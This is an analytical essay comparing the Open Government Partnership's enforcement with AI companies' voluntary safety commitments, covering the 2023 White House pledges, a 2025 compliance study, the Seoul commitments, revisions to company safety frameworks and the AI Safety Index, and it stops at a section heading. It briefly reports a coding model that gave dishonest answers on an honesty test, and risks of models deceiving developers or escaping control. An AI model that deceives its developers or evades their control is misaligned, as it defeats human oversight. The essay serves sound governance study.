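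The Open Government Partnership's *Response Policy Cases* page lists nine complaints. The Partnership dismissed two, one against Turkey and one against Israel. Of the other seven, at least four ended with the government outside the Partnership. Azerbaijan faced a complaint in March 2015, became inactive in May 2016 and was later permanently suspended. Hungary withdrew in December 2016, 17 months after a complaint about its treatment of civil society groups. The remaining cases concerned Australia, Mexico and Israel.

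This record supports the view that a voluntary body can punish only members who want to stay. The Hungarian government justified its exit much as the American government did nine years later. Hungary accused the Partnership of publishing "one-sided reports" with criticism from "so-called civic groups" (Fox News, *Hungary leaves anti-corruption group that criticized it*). After Azerbaijan's exclusion, a deputy close to its government told JAMnews that there was no benefit in belonging to organisations that took an "anti-Azerbaijani position" (*What does Azerbaijan's exclusion from the Open Government Partnership mean?*).

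In the United States, Biden officials responded to fairly mild criticism by creating a Secretariat and a committee. Trump officials dismantled both, although the Partnership's rules had stayed largely the same. Georgia's government answered letters and asked for extra time while it was a full member, but stopped communicating after the Partnership suspended it. The threat of suspension seems to have kept Georgia talking, though it did not stop parliament from passing the law.

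However, four cases are weak evidence about sanctions in general. The Response Policy covers only extreme conduct, by governments that have usually already decided to accept some foreign criticism. A penalty that fails against them might still deter a merely careless member, but the violations it prevented would not produce complaints.

Defenders of exclusion can also point out that the policy is meant to protect the Partnership's credibility as well as to change the offender. If a government can restrict campaign groups and remain a member in good standing, the public learns very little from any other government's membership. The offending government can even use its membership as cover. *Formal request to Open Government Partnership* (Howard, July 2025) accused the GSA of falsely claiming on its website that it had a current action plan and was working on it with the public. Neither Georgia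 nor the United States can now use membership to support such a claim.

A public exit also gives domestic critics grounds to attack the government. Hungary's opposition Socialist Party called the country's withdrawal an open admission of corruption. An official of the US campaign group Public Citizen told Nextgov that the US exit was another example of the administration abandoning democratic norms (*US withdraws from the Open Government Partnership*). Transparency International Georgia wrote in *Georgia Expelled from Open Government Partnership* (2026) that the country had lost its place in one of the most prestigious international platforms.

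These consequences are real but probably small. None of the four governments is known to have changed course because of them, and Georgia had already faced much more serious ones. The European Union had suspended accession talks and Freedom House had lowered the country's score, according to bne IntelliNews' *Georgia permanently suspended from Open Government Partnership over civic space restrictions* (2026). The prospect of EU membership helped drive Serbia's first action plan, but losing that prospect did not make Georgia's government change course. Suspension from the Open Government Partnership, a much less important body, was therefore unlikely to do so.

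The argument about credibility is stronger, but it depends on the Partnership reaching a verdict before the member leaves. Reviewers delivered their findings on Hungary six months before it withdrew, so critics could cite an independent judgment. The American government left before there were any findings, and its departure ended the inquiry. Requiring the Partnership to finish and publish any review it had begun, even if the member left, would not keep anyone in, but it would remove one advantage of leaving early.

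## The 2023 White House AI commitments

The first major commitments that AI companies made to a government had no complaints procedure, reviewer or deadlines, whereas the Open Government Partnership could open a case against a member that broke its rules. President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House on 21 July 2023 to announce the commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

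In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published scores for all 16 companies, based on what each had disclosed about its follow-through. The average was 53%, but that figure depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted the commitments and how much each company chose to publish.

### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments under three headings. For safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. For security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. For trust, they promised ways to recognise AI-generated audio and images, public reports on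 their models, research on risks to society, and AI systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the commitments were fairly specific. The companies agreed to give significant attention to five areas when red-teaming, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. They committed only "generally" to other aims, such as protecting children.

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant GPT-4 and its rivals. Most later flagship models probably fall within scope if "current" refers to the date of signing, but if the frontier moves with the industry, the promises require very little of a company that stays just behind the leader. For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) replaced the industry frontier with each company's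 own most advanced model. This brought smaller developers into scope, but the new text also softened the red-teaming commitment by requiring companies to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

Nobody had the job of monitoring the commitments. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". In September, the White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action, which may explain why it did not build a permanent system for checking them. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish evidence of what they had done. When Apple signed, experts were still sceptical about the pledges' "lack of teeth", according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant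 to sign onto White House's AI* (2024).

Journalists made some of the first checks. A year after the first seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting.

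### How the 2025 study worked

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. The promise to publish reports, for example, became seven indicators, covering topics including a model's capabilities, limitations and safety test results. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it had done what was promised, and 0 if not. The 16 companies received 480 scores in total.

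The researchers counted only evidence that came from the company itself and was available by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They first collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports and safety policies. Then they used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything else the company had done since the start of 2023, and read the pages it found.

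Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement and attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording. However, about half of the final scores were 1s, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

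For indicators tied to a particular model, the researchers scored each company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1. They did not check whether that model was powerful enough to fall within the commitments' scope.

### What the scores show

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment varied just as widely:

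| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 |
| Protection of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | None, or 1 by default |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 |
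| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None |

The study gives two average scores for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. In the latest full version, from September 2025, the average is 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results. The summary lists Palantir among 11 companies with 0%, but the detailed tables give it all three points by default because it does not develop frontier models. Leaving Palantir out, which is arguably the fairest treatment, gives 18%. The conference version has the same inconsistency. Its summary also gives the overall average as 54%, but the figure in the results of both versions is 53.3%.

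Default points matter even more for the highest-scoring commitment. Eight of the companies did not make models that generate audio or images, so they had nothing to mark, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them all four points. The eight that made such models averaged about 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Half of Palantir's 14 points were defaults. Apple, which had image features, received none of the four points that Palantir got by default.

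Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. More of the September companies received default points, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Without those points, the averages are about 67% and 37%. The first group's extra two months can hardly explain the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

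Signing early may not have mattered in itself. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, were all among the first seven signatories and averaged 74%. Inflection, the only non-member among the seven, scored 37%, much like the companies that signed later. Membership also directly raised a company's score, because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence for two of the indicators on information sharing.

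### How the wording affects a score

Scores for the commitment on outside reporting of flaws can differ widely depending on how a reader interprets it. The companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who disclose weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders for finding flaws.

The companies had promised either to create a new bounty or to extend an existing one to cover generative AI, but Wang and colleagues scored these as separate indicators. Google got one point out of two because it had extended an existing bounty but had not created a new one. Adobe, Amazon and Meta lost a point for the same reason. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got both points, while eight companies got neither. If either action is enough, Google kept its promise in full, and the average score for all 16 companies rises from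 34% to 50%.

The text also does not specify which flaws a bounty must cover. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first commitments, reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and counted this exclusion as a failure to comply. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks, citing a 2023 document as evidence that the programme did include such problems. Transformer also reported that the Google, Microsoft and Meta programmes excluded jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably complies, because the language is so vague.

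Wang and colleagues identify the commitment on societal risks as the clearest example of vague wording. To score "protecting children", they looked for steps such as partnerships with child safety organisations. Meta got the point for two such partnerships, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Salesforce got it for its role in a task force, based on a source from 2019, four years before the company signed. Companies therefore sometimes got credit for work already under way, as Open Government Partnership members did.

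Other indicators were much harder to satisfy. The companies promised to help citizens understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI, but none earned the point for it. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues did not count it because its description mentioned only capabilities.

Even a detailed promise left room for judgement in scoring. Companies could earn a point for red-teaming every listed risk. Google did not get it because its report did not cover a model's use of tools. Anthropic did, although the explanation in the study's tables mentions only national security, weapons and "trust and safety". Anthropic may have tested tool use, but the explanation does not show that it met the standard applied to Google.

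### Telling secrecy from inaction

A score of 0 can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without publishing enough about it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no points for red-teaming, partly because it had not said whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. It also sells services for detecting insider threats (employees who might steal or leak secrets), but got no point for insider threats because it had not said whether it protects its own AI systems in the same way.

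This problem is most serious for model weights, since a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. The criteria were also strict, requiring a company to describe controls on the weights themselves and giving no credit for general cloud security. Google got one of the three points. Google is unlikely to leave its most valuable models largely unprotected, so its score probably reflects what it disclosed more than what it did.

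A small change in a public document could change a score. Anthropic lost the point for restricting access to weights because its policy described access controls without saying they applied to weights. In July 2026, Anthropic described two-person controls and individual access checks for its models. If it already had these in 2024, it may have lost the point only because of how it described them.

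The method can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, partly because of a detailed report on o1. But according to Transformer, a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that OpenAI rushed its tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, and planned the launch party before knowing whether it was safe to release. Wang and colleagues had ruled out press reports and leaks as evidence, so testimony like this could not lower a score.

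Bigger firms probably have an advantage, because a company with a large policy and communications staff can publish more. Public reporting also accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, so companies that publish a lot benefit twice. Weighting all eight commitments equally lowers the overall average from 53% to 49%. Size does not fully explain the results, since Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, while Anthropic, which was far smaller, came second.

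Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have kept their promises without publishing any evidence. They defend their approach by noting that the companies made prominent public promises, say they support transparency, and can improve their scores by disclosing more. They also note that at least one company met each indicator on model weights, and they think this suggests that others could reveal more without weakening their security.

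This is a good argument for more disclosure, but a score of 0 is still not evidence of a broken promise. The scores for model weights would have been much easier to interpret with separate grades for "not started" and "no evidence available", like those the Open Government Partnership's reviewers use.

A score of 0 is stronger evidence of inaction for bug bounties, because a bounty depends on outsiders knowing about it and companies have little reason to keep one secret. There are exceptions, such as Cohere's invitation-only programme, which scored 0 because the company had published too little about it.

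### The three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state precisely what a company is trying to achieve and what evidence would show success. They also want commitments to fit each company or its role in the industry, because it makes little sense to ask a company that mostly doesn't develop models to protect model weights. Finally, they recommend public verification. Six months after signing, for instance, each company could publish a report explaining what it did for each commitment and whether it would have done so anyway.

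The White House had already adopted some of these ideas in 2024, in a separate set of voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations there because they run different platforms.

Open government commitments with clear milestones tended to make more progress, which supports the call for precision. The risk with tailored commitments is that a company that helps write its own promise can choose something easy, as many governments did in their action plans.

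Public reports would help only if someone checked them. Several companies had already published reports on how they were meeting the 2023 commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of their claims. Meta, for example, counted releasing documents about its models as information sharing, whereas the researchers looked for information that was not already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without specifying that it covered its AI systems.

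### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but this did not cancel the companies' commitments. However, the administration that had promised to remind the companies of their responsibilities had left office, and its announcements are now kept on an archived website. The study's evidence ends three weeks before the handover, so it cannot show whether the companies relaxed afterwards.

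In March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Removing a promise from a website makes the promise harder for outsiders to track, but does not prove that the company has stopped keeping it.

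Later that year, Wang and colleagues still praised Anthropic for a page that matched its commitments to its actions, and suggested that other companies do the same. By July 2026, Anthropic had organised the page by topic and linked much of its work on testing, security and reporting to other pledges, including the G7's code of conduct and the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. This is a reasonable way to handle overlapping promises, but it makes any one of them harder to follow from signature to completion.

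The 2023 commitments also have no clear end date. They last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, but nobody has the job of deciding when that has happened. Anthropic now has a separate framework for complying with rules that include SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. A company could argue that such laws have replaced some of its commitments, and a critic could reply that the rest still apply.

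## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the weakening of company safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, during a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first seven companies had signed the White House commitments ten months earlier, with no deadline. Under the new commitments, each company would publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests its AI models for and what it will do if they appear. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

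A company's safety framework is like a national action plan in the Open Government Partnership. In both cases, the signatory writes the document, decides how demanding to make it and publishes it by an agreed date. But the national plans ran for a fixed period, after which the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) graded them. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, and the Seoul text doesn't make anyone responsible for grading it.

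### What the companies agreed to in Seoul

The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. Four more companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added signatories as late as 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

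AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. The most important ones commit a company to a sequence of steps. It assesses the risks of its most capable models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and explains how it chose them. It then describes the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds. If no safeguards can keep them there, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

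Suppose a company decides that a model would be intolerable if it could guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can. The company can release the model only if filters reliably block such requests. If thieves could steal the model and remove the filters, the company may also have to stop developing it until security improves.

This is much more specific than the White House text, and the companies also accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But they choose the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They can withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do disproportionate harm. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check whether the companies follow their frameworks.

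The text also allows companies to change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Read literally, this means a company could drop the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy, explain why, and still comply. On a stricter reading, only the methods can change, because the company must still manage its risks effectively. Whether several companies' actions in 2026 complied depends on which reading is correct, and the text does not specify who decides.

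### Who published a framework

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of company frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and its companion study, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), give the position in December 2025, ten months after the deadline:

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
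| Published something else (2) | IBM, a summary of its existing AI governance; Samsung, a framework for AI that runs on devices |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

That is 12 of 20, or 60%. At least three of the 12 had little to do to meet the deadline, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when METR first compared them in August 2024. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Shortly before the Paris summit, Meta published its first framework and Google published a new version of its own.

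The Midas Project, the watchdog group that noticed Anthropic's missing web page, kept a separate tracker of the Seoul promises. In early 2025 the group concluded that companies had fallen short, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. It credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

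The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used information available up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework two years after signing. It did not examine the other four companies in the bottom row of the table, so METR's count remains the latest for all 20.

The companies promised to publish a safety framework, with no exception for those whose models aren't covered by the commitments. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind technically might argue that none of its models are covered. That would be a fair reason for a short framework, but not for failing to publish one.

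### Documents without the substance

xAI had a document by the deadline, but it consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings. The fuller version appeared in August 2025, six months late. It included an unusually clear rule, which barred xAI from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

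One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it writes and runs code on its own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. Outsiders could easily spot the conflict because the limit was a number, but xAI still decided which models it applied to.

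Cohere published a framework that deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real harms, but companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to set thresholds for severe risks and promise to stop if safeguards failed. METR found neither in Cohere's framework. Cohere's models may well be too weak to cause a catastrophe. If so, the company could have stated this and named the capability level at which its policy would change.

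Meta's 2025 framework did contain a promise to stop, but it limited security for its most dangerous models to what was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta could therefore reject a protection as too expensive and still comply with its framework.

METR's comparison found such gaps in six of the 12 frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. So by December 2025, six of the 20 signatories had put the central Seoul promise into a framework. Even this count may be generous, because METR recorded whether each element was present, not how firm it was.

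*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies. The median score was about 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times as much. The study also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. The scores cover only the documents, so a company with a poor framework may still be careful in practice, but outsiders would struggle to confirm it.

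### From a promise to stop to a promise that depends on rivals

The most important revisions concern what a company will do if it cannot make a model safe. The table compares the four companies whose pledges the Future of Life Institute describes as weakened.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, with room to lower them if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones (2025) | Firm promise to delay only if it has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards (2026) |
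| OpenAI | Not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks (2025) | The same framework leaves room to adjust requirements in response to competitors, according to a reviewer |
| Google DeepMind | Conditions for halting deployment and development | A reviewer judged that it had effectively voided earlier pause commitments (2026) |
| Meta | "We will stop development" if a model reaches critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate (2025) | Broader coverage of risks, but weaker pause commitments, according to a reviewer (2026) |

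Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the overall risk. In February 2026 the company replaced this policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain, whatever its rivals do, the safeguards it introduced in 2025 against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. It also recommends stricter standards for all developers, but says "we cannot commit to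 following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, sets out what the company will do in three competitive situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
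| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, which is when a company would be most tempted to relax its own. In that case Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It added a statement about pausing in situations the table doesn't list in April 2026, five weeks after the rewrite.

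The promises to delay also apply only to very capable models. Anthropic considers a model "highly capable" roughly when it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. A model could help design a new biological weapon without reaching that level. Anthropic promises safeguards for such a model, but the table's promises to delay would not apply to it.

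Anthropic's changelog lists smaller, earlier changes. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it put its new security standard into effect, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That is plausible, but a company also has the strongest incentive to relax a standard just as it has to meet it.

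The 2026 versions are stricter about disclosure. Anthropic now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, outside review of those reports in some circumstances, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The outside reviewers can publish their disagreements. These arrangements are closer to the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) than anything in the Seoul text. But the company selects the reviewers, subject to the approval of its own oversight trust, and the reviewers cannot stop a release.

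Google's promise was conditional earlier than the 2026 criticism suggests. In its February 2025 framework, published to meet the Seoul deadline, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some safeguards do much less good unless every relevant developer uses them. OpenAI's current framework also dates from 2025, and Anthropic's exception was in its October 2024 policy, so conditions tied to competitors were already common within a year of Seoul. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite went further by making all its firm promises to delay depend on where competitors stand.

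Meta's revision is harder to classify. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the April 2026 framework "more rigorous". This is true in one respect, because *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* adds loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, to the chemical, biological and cyber risks that Meta already covered. But a framework can cover more dangers while committing the company to less on each, so Meta's description and the reviewer's criticism may both be right.

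### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its Summer 2026 Index, seven outside experts assessed nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that people might lose control of), governance, and information sharing. The institute collected the evidence, and five of the companies also answered its survey. The experts gave a letter grade for each domain they covered, and the institute averaged the grades.

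| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Seoul promise to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Published |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | Signed but not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | Did not sign |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Published |
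| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Signed but not published |

Signing alone evidently indicates little about a company. Z.ai signed in Seoul and Alibaba did not, yet their scores are almost identical. Mistral also signed, but scored below both companies that had not. The five companies with frameworks scored higher on average, though they may have written them because they already took safety seriously.

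Reviewers found that even the better frameworks had few numerical thresholds, little independent auditing and unclear authority to stop a release. For example, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

These grades warrant caution. The institute campaigns on AI risk and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. Some indicators reflect those views directly. One records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another whether it completed the institute's own survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly,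 because their customers can add the safety controls they need.

The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. Like Wang and colleagues, the experts relied mostly on what companies disclosed, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy.

The finding that companies weakened their pledges depends less on the reviewers' general outlook, because anyone can compare the published texts. Anthropic's own documents confirm it for Anthropic, but the evidence for the other companies is thinner. In the institute's detailed discussion, the claims about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all come from one reviewer, although the summary presents them as a finding about the industry.

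Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying in a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the Index that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's text does not support quite so strong a claim. The company has replaced a broad promise to stop, which already had an exception for reckless competitors, with narrower promises to delay. This leaves it freer to release a dangerous model, but it is not a plan to release one.

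### Whether a lone pause would backfire

Anthropic defends the change mainly by arguing that the danger to society depends on all AI developers together. If one careful company stops while the others continue, it says, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

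Anthropic's argument is strongest when several companies are level, because stopping may then hand the lead to someone worse. A company far ahead of its rivals can wait without losing its lead, and Anthropic still promises to wait in that position. If a company is far behind, its pause makes little difference to the overall pace. But continuing also does harm, since each new release gives rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic discusses this harm much less than the harm from leaving the race.

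Anthropic also changed its policy before the problem it feared had occurred. In February 2026, it wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It had put its 2025 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. Revising a promise in advance is arguably more honest than breaking it in a crisis, and Anthropic published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. But the 2025 policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, so it could have kept its broader promise until that happened.

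Conditional promises can work in principle. In the tariff model of Downs and his co-authors, each country keeps its tariffs low because the other will retaliate if it cheats. But unlike tariffs, a company's safeguards are mostly not public. Anthropic promises to match its competitors only if it has "strong evidence" about all of them, so one secretive rival would be enough to keep the promise from taking effect. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

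Suppose two companies each promise to delay a dangerous model if the other has strong safeguards. If neither has them, both can release dangerous models without breaking their promises. To prevent this, one company has to act first or both have to act together. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these statements were conditional on other leading companies in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. None specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

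These statements fit the companies' argument, since a company that sincerely feared pausing alone would want a joint pause. But the companies would give up nothing by making them if a joint pause never came. Blaming competitors is also convenient, as blaming the budget was for ministries.

Competition explains only some of the weaknesses in the frameworks. A company that fears pausing while its rivals continue has a reason to qualify its promise to stop. But that fear doesn't justify being vague about who can halt a release or whether an outside auditor can check that the company followed its own rules, since settling these matters would put it at little disadvantage.

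### Whether the early thresholds were unworkable

Anthropic (2026) gave a second reason for the new policy: the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

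A dispute over OpenAI's framework supports the point that thresholds are hard to write. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that the framework required such a model to have safeguards against acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

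Google had a similar dispute that month. Its framework called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google then released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, Gallagher inferred that the updated mode had been running on this new model all along. Google may dispute the watchdog's inference, but a published evaluation would have settled the question.

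Ambiguous thresholds alone do not justify dropping a promise to stop. A company could write better ones, or agree to treat doubtful cases as dangerous. Anthropic had been treating them that way, applying its stricter safeguards when it could not rule out that a model needed them. It argues that this becomes impossible at higher levels, citing a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". At that level, a cautious rule could force Anthropic to stop while others continued, so the argument about thresholds depends on the argument about pausing alone.

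Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less flattering reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company into a very expensive delay, and its own employees made that finding. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Gallagher, who quotes him, cites the pressure as evidence that companies should not judge their own compliance.

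Karnofsky's account is a good argument against the old arrangement, but Anthropic could have relieved the pressure in another way. It reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold, when it could have kept them and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have left the problem of competition unsolved, and few companies would willingly give an outsider the power to delay their main product.

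## The September 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American AI companies promised President Trump that outside auditors would check their safety controls. The 2023 accord had made nobody responsible for checking compliance, and the 2024 Seoul accord had committed companies only to explaining what part outsiders played, if any.

Trump published the new accord as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the White House also calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" normally refers to AI far more capable than any person, but here it just means AI, as *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, points out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" in official vocabulary, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The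 accord therefore covers models that companies are already building and selling.

### Four layers of control

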